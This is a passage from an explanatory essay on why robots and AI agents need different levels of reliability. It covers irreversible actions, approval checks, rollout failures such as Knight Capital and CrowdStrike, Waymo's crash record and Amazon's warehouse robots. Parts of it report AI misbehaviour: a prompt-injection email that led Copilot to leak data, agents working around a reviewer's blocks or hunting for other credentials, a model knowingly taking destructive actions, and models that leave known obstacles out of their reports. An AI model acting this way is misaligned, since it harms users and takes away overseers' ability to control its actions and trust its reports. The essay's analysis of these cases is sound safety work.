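| A password or access token | Replace it | Whatever someone did with it before then |
| A credit card number | Issue a new card | The trouble of disputing false charges |
| A company's unpublished results | Publish them to everyone at once | Trades that people made in the meantime |
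| The address of someone in hiding | Move them | The danger before the move, and the loss of a home |
| A medical diagnosis | None | Everything |

The first two are compensable if the owner acts quickly, but disclosing the diagnosis is irreversible. An agent's developer could therefore let the agent handle replaceable secrets but give it no access to medical records.

An email can also endanger lives. In February 2022, an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to contacts outside the government, believing it held about 150 names. It actually held details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban for working with British forces. The ministry found out in August 2023, when someone posted part of the spreadsheet on Facebook. The government then set up a secret relocation route that it expected to cost about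 £850 million. A review for the ministry concluded in 2025 that appearing in the spreadsheet was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, so the danger may have been smaller than ministers first feared. No AI was involved, but an agent with an email account and access to the same folder could make the same mistake, because hidden rows in a spreadsheet are easy for both people and agents to overlook.

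A stranger's text can change what an agent does, which was not a risk with the British official. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an unrelated question, it could read that email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Such an attack would have leaked data without deleting it, so restoring the user's files would not have helped.

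### The same failure everywhere at once

A person who sends a wrong payment or deletes the wrong folder usually notices before repeating the mistake many times. Software can repeat a mistake faster than anyone can react, and identical copies can make it in many places at once.

Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, updated its order system before the market opened on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. The update reused an old switch. On the seven updated servers, the switch turned on a new feature, but on the eighth it turned on a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the function kept sending orders.

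Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $115 per trade. Any one of those trades alone would have been a trivial mistake that Knight could have corrected with an opposite trade. The exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, so for the rest Knight had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, at a loss. Within days, the firm needed investors to rescue it.

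Engineers suspected the new code and rolled it back on the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse. The switch was still on, so those servers began running the old function too. Rolling back code is safe only if everything that depends on it is rolled back as well.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update changed a data file that CrowdStrike's software used to recognize attacks. The software was built to handle 20 values, but the new file made it read a 21st, and reading past the end of the list crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files failed to catch the problem because of a bug. The company sent files of this kind to all its customers at once, although it released its main software in stages.

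CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. But most of the computers that kept crashing at startup couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, and on many machines someone had to start Windows in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. Most of these machines had lost no important data, and the repair was simple, yet the insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights.

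A single robot can't do damage on this scale, because it can harm only what is within reach and each movement takes time. A robot that handles an object every ten seconds makes 270 movements in 45 minutes, so it would take nearly 15,000 such robots to match the number of actions that Knight's software took in the same period. But a single mistake by a robot can be far worse than a single bad trade, because one bad movement can scald a child.

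A fleet of robots running the same software carries some of the same danger as Knight's and CrowdStrike's systems. Say a company has 1,000 household robots that each put down 200 objects a day, and an update makes them misjudge the edge of a table once in 100 times. They will drop 2,000 objects on the first day. If the company tries the update on ten robots first, those ten will drop 20 that day.

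Tesla had a milder version of this problem in October 2021. It sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to selected owners, and some cars began giving false collision warnings or braking for no reason. Tesla disabled the affected features and issued a corrected version within days, then recalled 11,704 cars. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries. The cars had drivers at the wheel who could respond, which a driverless fleet would not.

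A robot fleet can also fail together without a bad update. When much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, the traffic lights went dark and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm, and that so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed. Waiting for a response is a reasonable safe state for one car at one junction, but many cars waiting at once blocked traffic, and Waymo had to suspend its service.

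## Approval before irreversible actions

An agent can't undo leaking a diagnosis and can't count on recovering a wire transfer, so such actions have to be checked beforehand. The check takes time even when the agent was about to do the right thing, and the total delay depends partly on how often agents take irreversible actions.

### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Customers' agents made these calls through the company's public interface. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of all the calls, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement to ask for approval.

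Waghmare and Sufi rated 21.5% of agents' tools as irreversible. This is compatible with the previous figure because agents may use irreversible tools less often than other tools. For example, an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends.

The 0.8% is a rough estimate for one company's customers. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying conversations. When they checked Claude's labels on other data, some indicated human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. They also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Judging each call separately misses some dangers, because a deleted database may be recoverable until a later call deletes the backup. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo. Agents that handle payments or customer complaints probably take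 irreversible actions more often.

Even if few calls are irreversible, many jobs may include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-call jobs would include at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>). Real calls aren't independent, because the task determines which tools an agent uses. An agent that answers complaints may send an email in every job, while one that tidies up code may never do anything irreversible. If every job had 100 calls, the share of jobs with an irreversible action could be as low as 0.8%, if every call in those jobs were irreversible, or as high as 80%, if no job had more than one. Anthropic can't narrow this range because it can't reliably tell which calls on its public interface belong to the same job.

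### Ways to check first

A *preview* shows what an action would do without doing it. For example, an agent can display the recipients and text of an email before sending it. But previews can go out of date. If someone adds 400 names to a mailing list after the user has approved a message to 40 people, the approval no longer covers what the agent is about to do. Software can prevent this by saving the list with the approval and asking the user again if the list changes.

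*Delayed sending*, as in Gmail's "Undo Send", helps only if a person or a program checks the message before the delay runs out.

A *spending limit* reduces the loss from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. If a limit cut the payment agent's loss from each uncaught mistake from $2,000 to $200, its break-even failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 4.5%. The agent would also need a daily limit, because ten wrong payments of $200 would cost as much as one of $2,000.

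A program can also refuse any action that cannot be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses rules, written by hand, that describe how to reverse each tool's effects. Before an agent changes anything, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would restore the earlier state. It scores each step from 0 to 1, with deductions for losses such as cancellation fees, and refuses the action if any step scores below 0.8.

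They tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores don't directly measure how much harm the refusals prevented, and that benefit might have justified some of the loss. But customers often ask for things that can't be undone, so an agent that refuses all of these requests won't be much use to a shop.

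The remaining option is *human confirmation*, where the agent stops and a person decides. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent take compensable actions within a budget that someone has approved in advance, but requiring explicit authorization for every irreversible action.

### What asking costs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the number of interruptions by replaying recorded agent runs and counting the calls for which different rules would have required approval. The recordings included 1,209 harmless runs, with 8,761 calls, and 29 runs in which an attacker's instructions had led the agent to do something harmful that the researchers could trace to a particular call.

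| When the software asks | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions it would have asked about, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's rule | 1,904 | 29 |

An approval rule based on how reversible each action is would have interrupted about 22% of calls, or 1.57 per run, slightly more than the simple rule of asking before every change. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have finished without an interruption. The reversibility rule did better than the simple rule on attacks, but only because it treated web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

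All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the approval requests, though a refusal might have changed what the agent did next. The share of calls needing approval is far above Anthropic's 0.8%, partly because the rule also requires approval for compensable actions.

If a person took 30 seconds over each request, a company with 1,000 such runs an hour would need 13 people to approve actions full time. Asking is worthwhile when *f* × *r* × *L* exceeds the cost of the reader's time, where *f* is the agent's failure rate, *r* is the share of mistakes the reader catches and *L* is the harm from a mistake. Suppose 30 seconds of the reader's time costs 50 cents, the agent gets 0.5% of its actions wrong and the reader catches 90% of those mistakes. Each request then prevents an average of $9 of harm if a mistake costs $2,000, but only 4.5 cents if it costs $10.

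### Whether people read what they approve

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn off approval requests more often than new users do. Full automatic approval was on in about 20% of sessions among people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times, and in more than 40% among those who had used it about 750 times. The agent asked about every action by default, so some of this increase may come from people discovering that they could turn the requests off.

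Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise reversible edits, but it protects poorly against irreversible actions, because one command can delete a database before the user has read it.

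Users who keep approval requests on may not be reading them either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

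An automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked the dangerous command in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%). People rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, people would have caught about 16.

If the reviewer catches only 5% of mistakes, the approval request for a $2,000 payment prevents an average of 50 cents of harm, which is no more than the reviewer's time costs. Someone who approves without reading spends less than 30 seconds but also provides little protection.

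Anthropic sells the automated check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people might read more carefully when the agent is working on their company's database. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% leaves much room for improvement. The comparison is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure doesn't distinguish necessary blocks from mistaken ones.

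In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may disagree with plans more often, but the difference suggests that people pay attention when a request requires a real decision. A developer might therefore get better supervision by having the agent ask once about a plan to delete three databases than by having it ask about each of the 40 commands that carry out the plan.

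Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if they see few such requests, though most of the testers missed the dangerous request even early in a session.

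### How often models avoid harmful actions by themselves

An agent that recognizes a dangerous action and doesn't attempt it needs less supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this ability in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the test with and without a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

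The table shows how often each kind of harm occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier model.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
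| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra avoided destructive actions even without the written policy. It did worse on transactions and data leaks, which are often harder to reverse. The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths, so much of that model's problem seems to have been that it hadn't been told when to ask for approval. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks.

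These rates come from tasks designed to cause mistakes, so Astra's 4.3% isn't comparable to the payment agent's 0.5% limit. The rates of zero are also uncertain, because by the rule of three, 300 tasks without a destructive action would rule out only a rate above 1%.

Approval also fails if an agent looks for a way around a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting each task just after an automated reviewer had blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did. In another test, where the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in that test were mostly low, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also looked for another credential after hitting an obstacle.

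Newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding tests more than GPT-5.5 did. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognized these actions as transgressions while taking them. If so, teaching a model which actions are dangerous won't be enough to prevent them.

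OpenAI released its current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That could undermine human approval, because a user who relies on these reports may approve the next step without knowing what went wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with a real bank account.

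### How long the action can wait

A software agent can usually stop before an irreversible action and wait for approval. For example, it can leave an email unsent overnight and continue from the same point in the morning. Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and about 11% of these stops are to get approval or confirmation.

Waiting for approval still slows the work. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who takes five minutes to answer can easily delay the agent for longer than its work takes. Some software jobs can't wait. A cheap fare may sell out, and a website that is down loses sales while its repair agent waits for permission. Knight Capital's system sent nearly 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to approve individually.

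A robot in motion often has less than a second to act, which is too short to get a person's approval. A mug that slips from a gripper 90 centimetres above the floor lands in 0.43 seconds, before anyone could read a request for help. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 56 metres in the five seconds that a quick reply might take. A machine can stop to ask only if it has a safe state to wait in, and a walking robot that is already falling doesn't have one.

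Robots can ask for approval during pauses in their motion. A robot arm can hold still before it cuts a piece of expensive cloth, and a care robot can ask before it starts to lift a patient. Designers can plan the work so that the robot asks at these points, much as a programmer can have an agent prepare a payment and ask before sending it. A robot making tea can ask whether the cup is in the right place before it tips the kettle. Once the water is falling, only the robot's own controller can react fast enough to correct the pour.

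## Cases that separate physical action from high stakes

Robots usually do physical work that could hurt someone, while software agents usually do digital work that couldn't, so comparing a typical robot with a typical agent can't show whether physical action or high stakes explains the difference in required reliability. Low-stakes physical tasks and high-stakes digital tasks are more useful for this. If the severity of failures explains why robots must be so reliable, the required reliability should depend on the stakes, whether the work is physical or digital. Robots that do harmless chores should also come into wide use while they still make many mistakes.

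| Type of work | Example | Reliability | In use since | Who deals with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, low stakes | Robot vacuums | No good public figure | 2002 | The owner frees a stuck vacuum |
| Physical, low stakes | Putting goods on shelves at Amazon | 85.9% of attempts | By 2025 | The robot retries, and staff pick up what it drops |
| Physical, low stakes | Folding T-shirts | 98.3% in one test | Mostly trials | Staff reset the scene |
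| Physical, high stakes | Waymo's driverless cars | About one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles | 2020 | Remote staff answer the car's questions |
| Software, low stakes | Drafts and code on a separate branch | Programmers accepted about 30% of suggestions in 2023 | 2022 | The user reads the result |
| Software, high stakes | Flight-control software | Target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 1988 | Backup computers and pilots |
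| Software, high stakes | Bank ledgers | No single target | 1959 | Staff reconcile and audit the accounts |

### Software at both levels of stakes

People adopted AI coding tools long before the tools were reliable. GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, to the public in 2022. A year later it reported that programmers accepted about 30% of the suggestions. That rate doesn't measure correctness, because programmers reject working code they don't want and accept code with bugs. But a programmer lost only a few seconds reading a bad suggestion. Today's agents are far better, and when they work on a separate branch, most of their mistakes are nearly as easy to discard.

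An airliner's flight-control software has to meet a much stricter standard. In digital fly-by-wire, which the Airbus A320 brought to airliners in 1988, computers translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. The A320 has flight-control computers of two different designs, so that one programming error is unlikely to disable them all.

Test flights can't confirm a target as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more thorough checking the worse a failure could be, but it doesn't assign software a failure rate. Even software that meets its specification can kill people. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a program that worked as specified repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

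Flight-control software is also an awkward example of digital work because it moves an aircraft. Bank bookkeeping, which Bank of America began moving to computers in 1959, is a clearer example. Because banks record each payment in two accounts, many mistakes leave the books unbalanced. Staff can usually correct a wrong entry once they find it.

People don't always insist on reliability when the stakes are high. In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office trusted the system over the people who ran its branches, and prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 of them. Some of them went to prison, and although an accountant can correct a false entry in minutes, that harm can't be undone.

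High-stakes software has the weakest evidence of the four types. One of its examples acts physically, the other has no published error rate, and neither involves a language model. The examples still show that software can face stricter requirements than most robots, and that stakes don't determine when a technology arrives. Mistakes by flight-control software and by a driverless car can both kill, but airliners with this software arrived 32 years before driverless cars. Engineers can specify what flight-control software should do in nearly every situation, but nobody can do that for driving on a city street.

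### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only driverless car company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate, because the others don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
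|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were therefore in about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, it uses police reports from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would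 still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, checked this in another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify cut the 1,692 records to 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

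IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% less common with the driverless cars than with human drivers, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The results for all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little mileage data. The IIHS analysis isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison can't show who crashes more often, but its results fit Waymo's finding that its cars do especially well at intersections.

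Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers that we don't know. One difficulty is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional. Waymo says no public data would allow a fair comparison with taxi drivers. A report from Impact NYC attempted one and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls that claim wrong. With only about three such crashes in Waymo's own count, a slightly different definition of "serious" could double the rate.

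There is even less evidence on deaths. Waymo has driven roughly as far as the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Counting deaths is also complicated. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and threw him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

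### Recalls and investigations in 2026

The crash comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had problems in the autumn of 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. Another car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

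California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had already halted them in California once that year over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

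Waymo also issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was over closed lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem by the end of November, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic and then briefly lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already corrected that fault with a software update. Earlier in the year, it had issued a recall over flooded roads.

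Federal regulators at NHTSA are examining whether an update that Waymo released in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations happened after the update. NHTSA and federal crash investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

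Nobody had been hurt, but California banned the cars from freeways because they might have hurt a construction worker. No regulator would have cared if warehouse robots had driven into the wrong aisle 11 times in six weeks. In this case, the stakes clearly determined how much reliability people demanded.

### How much of the delay came from rare crashes

In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023. Nobody has measured how much of this time went into avoiding rare, severe crashes, but two comparisons give a rough idea.

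Waymo began carrying members of the public in Phoenix in 2017 with an employee at the wheel. The cars could already do most of the driving. Waymo probably spent much of the next three and a half years fixing mistakes too rare for most passengers to see, although it also had to make sure a car could recover from problems without a driver.

The other comparison is with Starship Technologies, which started in 2014 and had small delivery robots running a commercial service on sidewalks by 2018. These robots also encounter pedestrians and road crossings, but they weigh about 35 kilograms and move at roughly walking pace, so they have about 50 joules of kinetic energy. A two-tonne car at 25 miles an hour has about 125,000. Starship took about four years and Waymo took eleven. The seven-year difference overstates the effect of the stakes, because sidewalks are easier to navigate than roads and a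 slow robot can just stop.

These comparisons suggest that rare crashes account for between a third and two-thirds of Waymo's eleven years, though both are rough and the true share could fall outside that range. The caution was reasonable, since Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes, one involving Uber in 2018 and the other Cruise, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programs.

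### Harmless chores at the end of 2026

The popularity of robot vacuums fits the explanation. People buy tens of millions of robots a year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Early versions of the Roomba, which iRobot launched in 2002, got stuck on cables and under furniture. Some later models ran over dog mess and spread it around the house, and iRobot didn't promise a vacuum that would avoid it until 2021. Millions of people bought the vacuums anyway, because they could free a stuck one in seconds and run it again the next day.

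Warehouses provide better numbers. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe an Amazon robot that puts goods into crowded fabric shelves, and they report what happened in 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot put the item away correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
| The item didn't go in, but the robot kept hold of it | 9.3% | The item goes back in the queue |
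| Something fell on the floor | 3.8% | Someone picks it up |
| Another defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | Someone may need to fix it |
| The robot damaged something | 0.24% | Amazon may lose the item |

This robot has less than one nine of reliability (under 90%), yet it works in a real warehouse at nearly human speed. In March 2025 it put away 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor managed 243. Hudson and colleagues expect even a mature version to have some harmless failures, which they hope to reduce to about 3%, but they say damage must be very rare for the robot to make commercial sense. Even within one low-stakes job, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm each kind of failure does.

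Another Amazon robot, Vulcan, takes items off shelves. Early in 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%), according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, from the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). It also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it couldn't find a way to reach the item. If the attempts made up the rest, Vulcan completed about 73% of all requests.

But robots like these haven't spread very far. In October 2026, only a few thousand of Amazon's more than one million robots were arms that handle goods or parcels. Most of the others carry things, including a model that can lift shelves weighing 567 kilograms. A loaded shelf can do far more harm than an arm holding a bottle of shampoo. Amazon manages the danger by having the robots bring shelves to people who stay at the edge of the storage area. The arms are still much rarer, which suggests that danger isn't the main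 obstacle to their spread.

Amazon's robotic arms may be catching up. The company plans to more than double their number in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). However, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a system of several coordinated arms that Amazon had stopped using by February 2026, according to an update to the same page.

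Robots still don't do most household chores that need hands. Folding a T-shirt carries little risk of harm, and Levine's argument about dishes suggests that people would tolerate some mistakes. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid and planned for its staff to steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. So at least one company was willing to sell a robot that couldn't yet do the work reliably, but it expected to need people to help.

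### The cost of rescuing a stopped robot

A robot can need high reliability even if its failures harm nobody. Gonzalez, in *The 99.9% Chasm*, argues that a picking robot needs to succeed 99.9% of the time. He works for Nomagic, which sells picking robots, so he has an interest in making reliability sound decisive, but the arithmetic is easy to check. A robot that attempts 600 picks an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails six times an hour. Suppose each failure stops the robot until a worker comes over and spends two minutes on it:

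| Success rate | Rescues per hour | Worker's time per hour | Robots one worker can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 120 minutes | Half of one |
| 95% | 30 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 99% | 6 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 50 |

These figures exclude the time the robot spends waiting. At 99%, it would work for ten minutes and then wait for two, so it would attempt about 500 picks an hour instead of 600. At 90%, it would wait two minutes after every minute of work and attempt only 200.

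Nobody gets hurt in this example and nothing breaks, but a robot that succeeds 95% of the time still needs a full-time worker to rescue it. In the break-even formula, *c* is the cost of correcting a failure, which here is the cost of a rescue. A coding agent also has to try again when its program fails a test, but its software starts the next attempt automatically for a few cents. Physical failures therefore tend to cost more, even when the extra cost is only a person's time.

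Better design can avoid many of the rescues. At the rates Hudson and colleagues report, their robot fails harmlessly about 24 times an hour and puts the item back in the queue each time. It also drops things about ten times an hour, but a worker can collect several at once while the robot keeps going. A success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot is worth using. *Habilis-β* (2026) instead measures how much work a robot does per hour and how long it runs before someone has to step in.

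Robots may need a lot of staff time even when nothing goes wrong. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that carry supplies around a hospital and need staff to load, unload and clean them. On the paper's daily scale, one robot needed about 29 minutes of staff time, and four robots needed between 96 and 100 minutes. Every robot fleet in that comparison had more late deliveries than a hospital using only people.

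### Why harmless work is still difficult

The clearest evidence that difficult perception and contact make robots fail more often comes from Amazon's stowing robot, which does an easier and a harder version of the same job. Sometimes it can put an item straight into free space, and at other times it has to push the existing contents aside with a thin metal plank. It failed in 9.3% of attempts when it could use free space and in 33.3% when it had to push. The warehouse and the consequences of dropping an item were the same in both cases, but pushing required more contact, and the robot was less able to judge things like a blister pack hidden behind the lip of a shelf.

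Scarce data probably matters too, but having data hasn't solved the problem for Amazon. In one test, a model trained on real attempts chose better places to put items and raised the stowing robot's speed from about 308 to 326 items an hour. Another learned model raised the success rate of Robin, a parcel-sorting arm, from 92.28% to 93.73%. These models only choose where to grasp or place an item, so we can infer little from them about what more data would do for a robot that learns whole movements. The fleet that cut its average failure rate from 19% to 2.7% suggests that practice on the right task can help much more.

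Robots' slowness is a weaker explanation in factories and warehouses, because robots can work longer hours than people. At their measured speeds, Amazon's robot would put away 4,480 items in a 20-hour day, while a person would put away 1,944 in eight hours. Speed matters more in a home, where the owner may want the laundry done before dinner.

There is little public evidence on wear. A gripper making 600 picks an hour for 20 hours a day would close about 4.4 million times a year, which would strain most mechanisms. A home robot folding 30 items a day would make only 11,000 folds a year. Wear is therefore more likely to limit warehouse robots than household ones, unless the household robots have much more delicate hands.

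### How safety limits hold robots back

Some of this difficulty may come from the danger of injury. A robot that stays below the reduced speed of 250 millimetres a second needs at least eight seconds to move its hand two metres. A picking robot attempting 600 picks an hour has six seconds for each, so it couldn't keep up if every pick required two metres of movement. It has to move faster, which usually means keeping people away from it, and a family can't do that in its kitchen the way a warehouse can with a fence.

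Limits on force have a similar effect. A basket of wet laundry can easily be too heavy for a Class I robot, which is limited to 50 newtons of force. A robot strong enough to carry the basket can also hurt someone, even though doing the laundry is harmless. If the risk of injury keeps robots out of homes, they can't practise there, which could also slow their learning.

The soldering robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) takes longer per cycle than a person, but without interruptions it would overtake a person about an hour into a shift, because people take breaks. In practice, it has to slow down or pause for safety whenever a worker comes to load or remove parts, roughly every 12 to 15 minutes. This reduces its output somewhat, but the robot is still useful.

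Robots that work inside an enclosure help separate the two explanations because they can move quickly without endangering anyone. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers built Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized laundry-folding machine with robot arms inside. It still took several minutes to fold a T-shirt. Its planned price was about $16,000, and the company went bankrupt in 2019.
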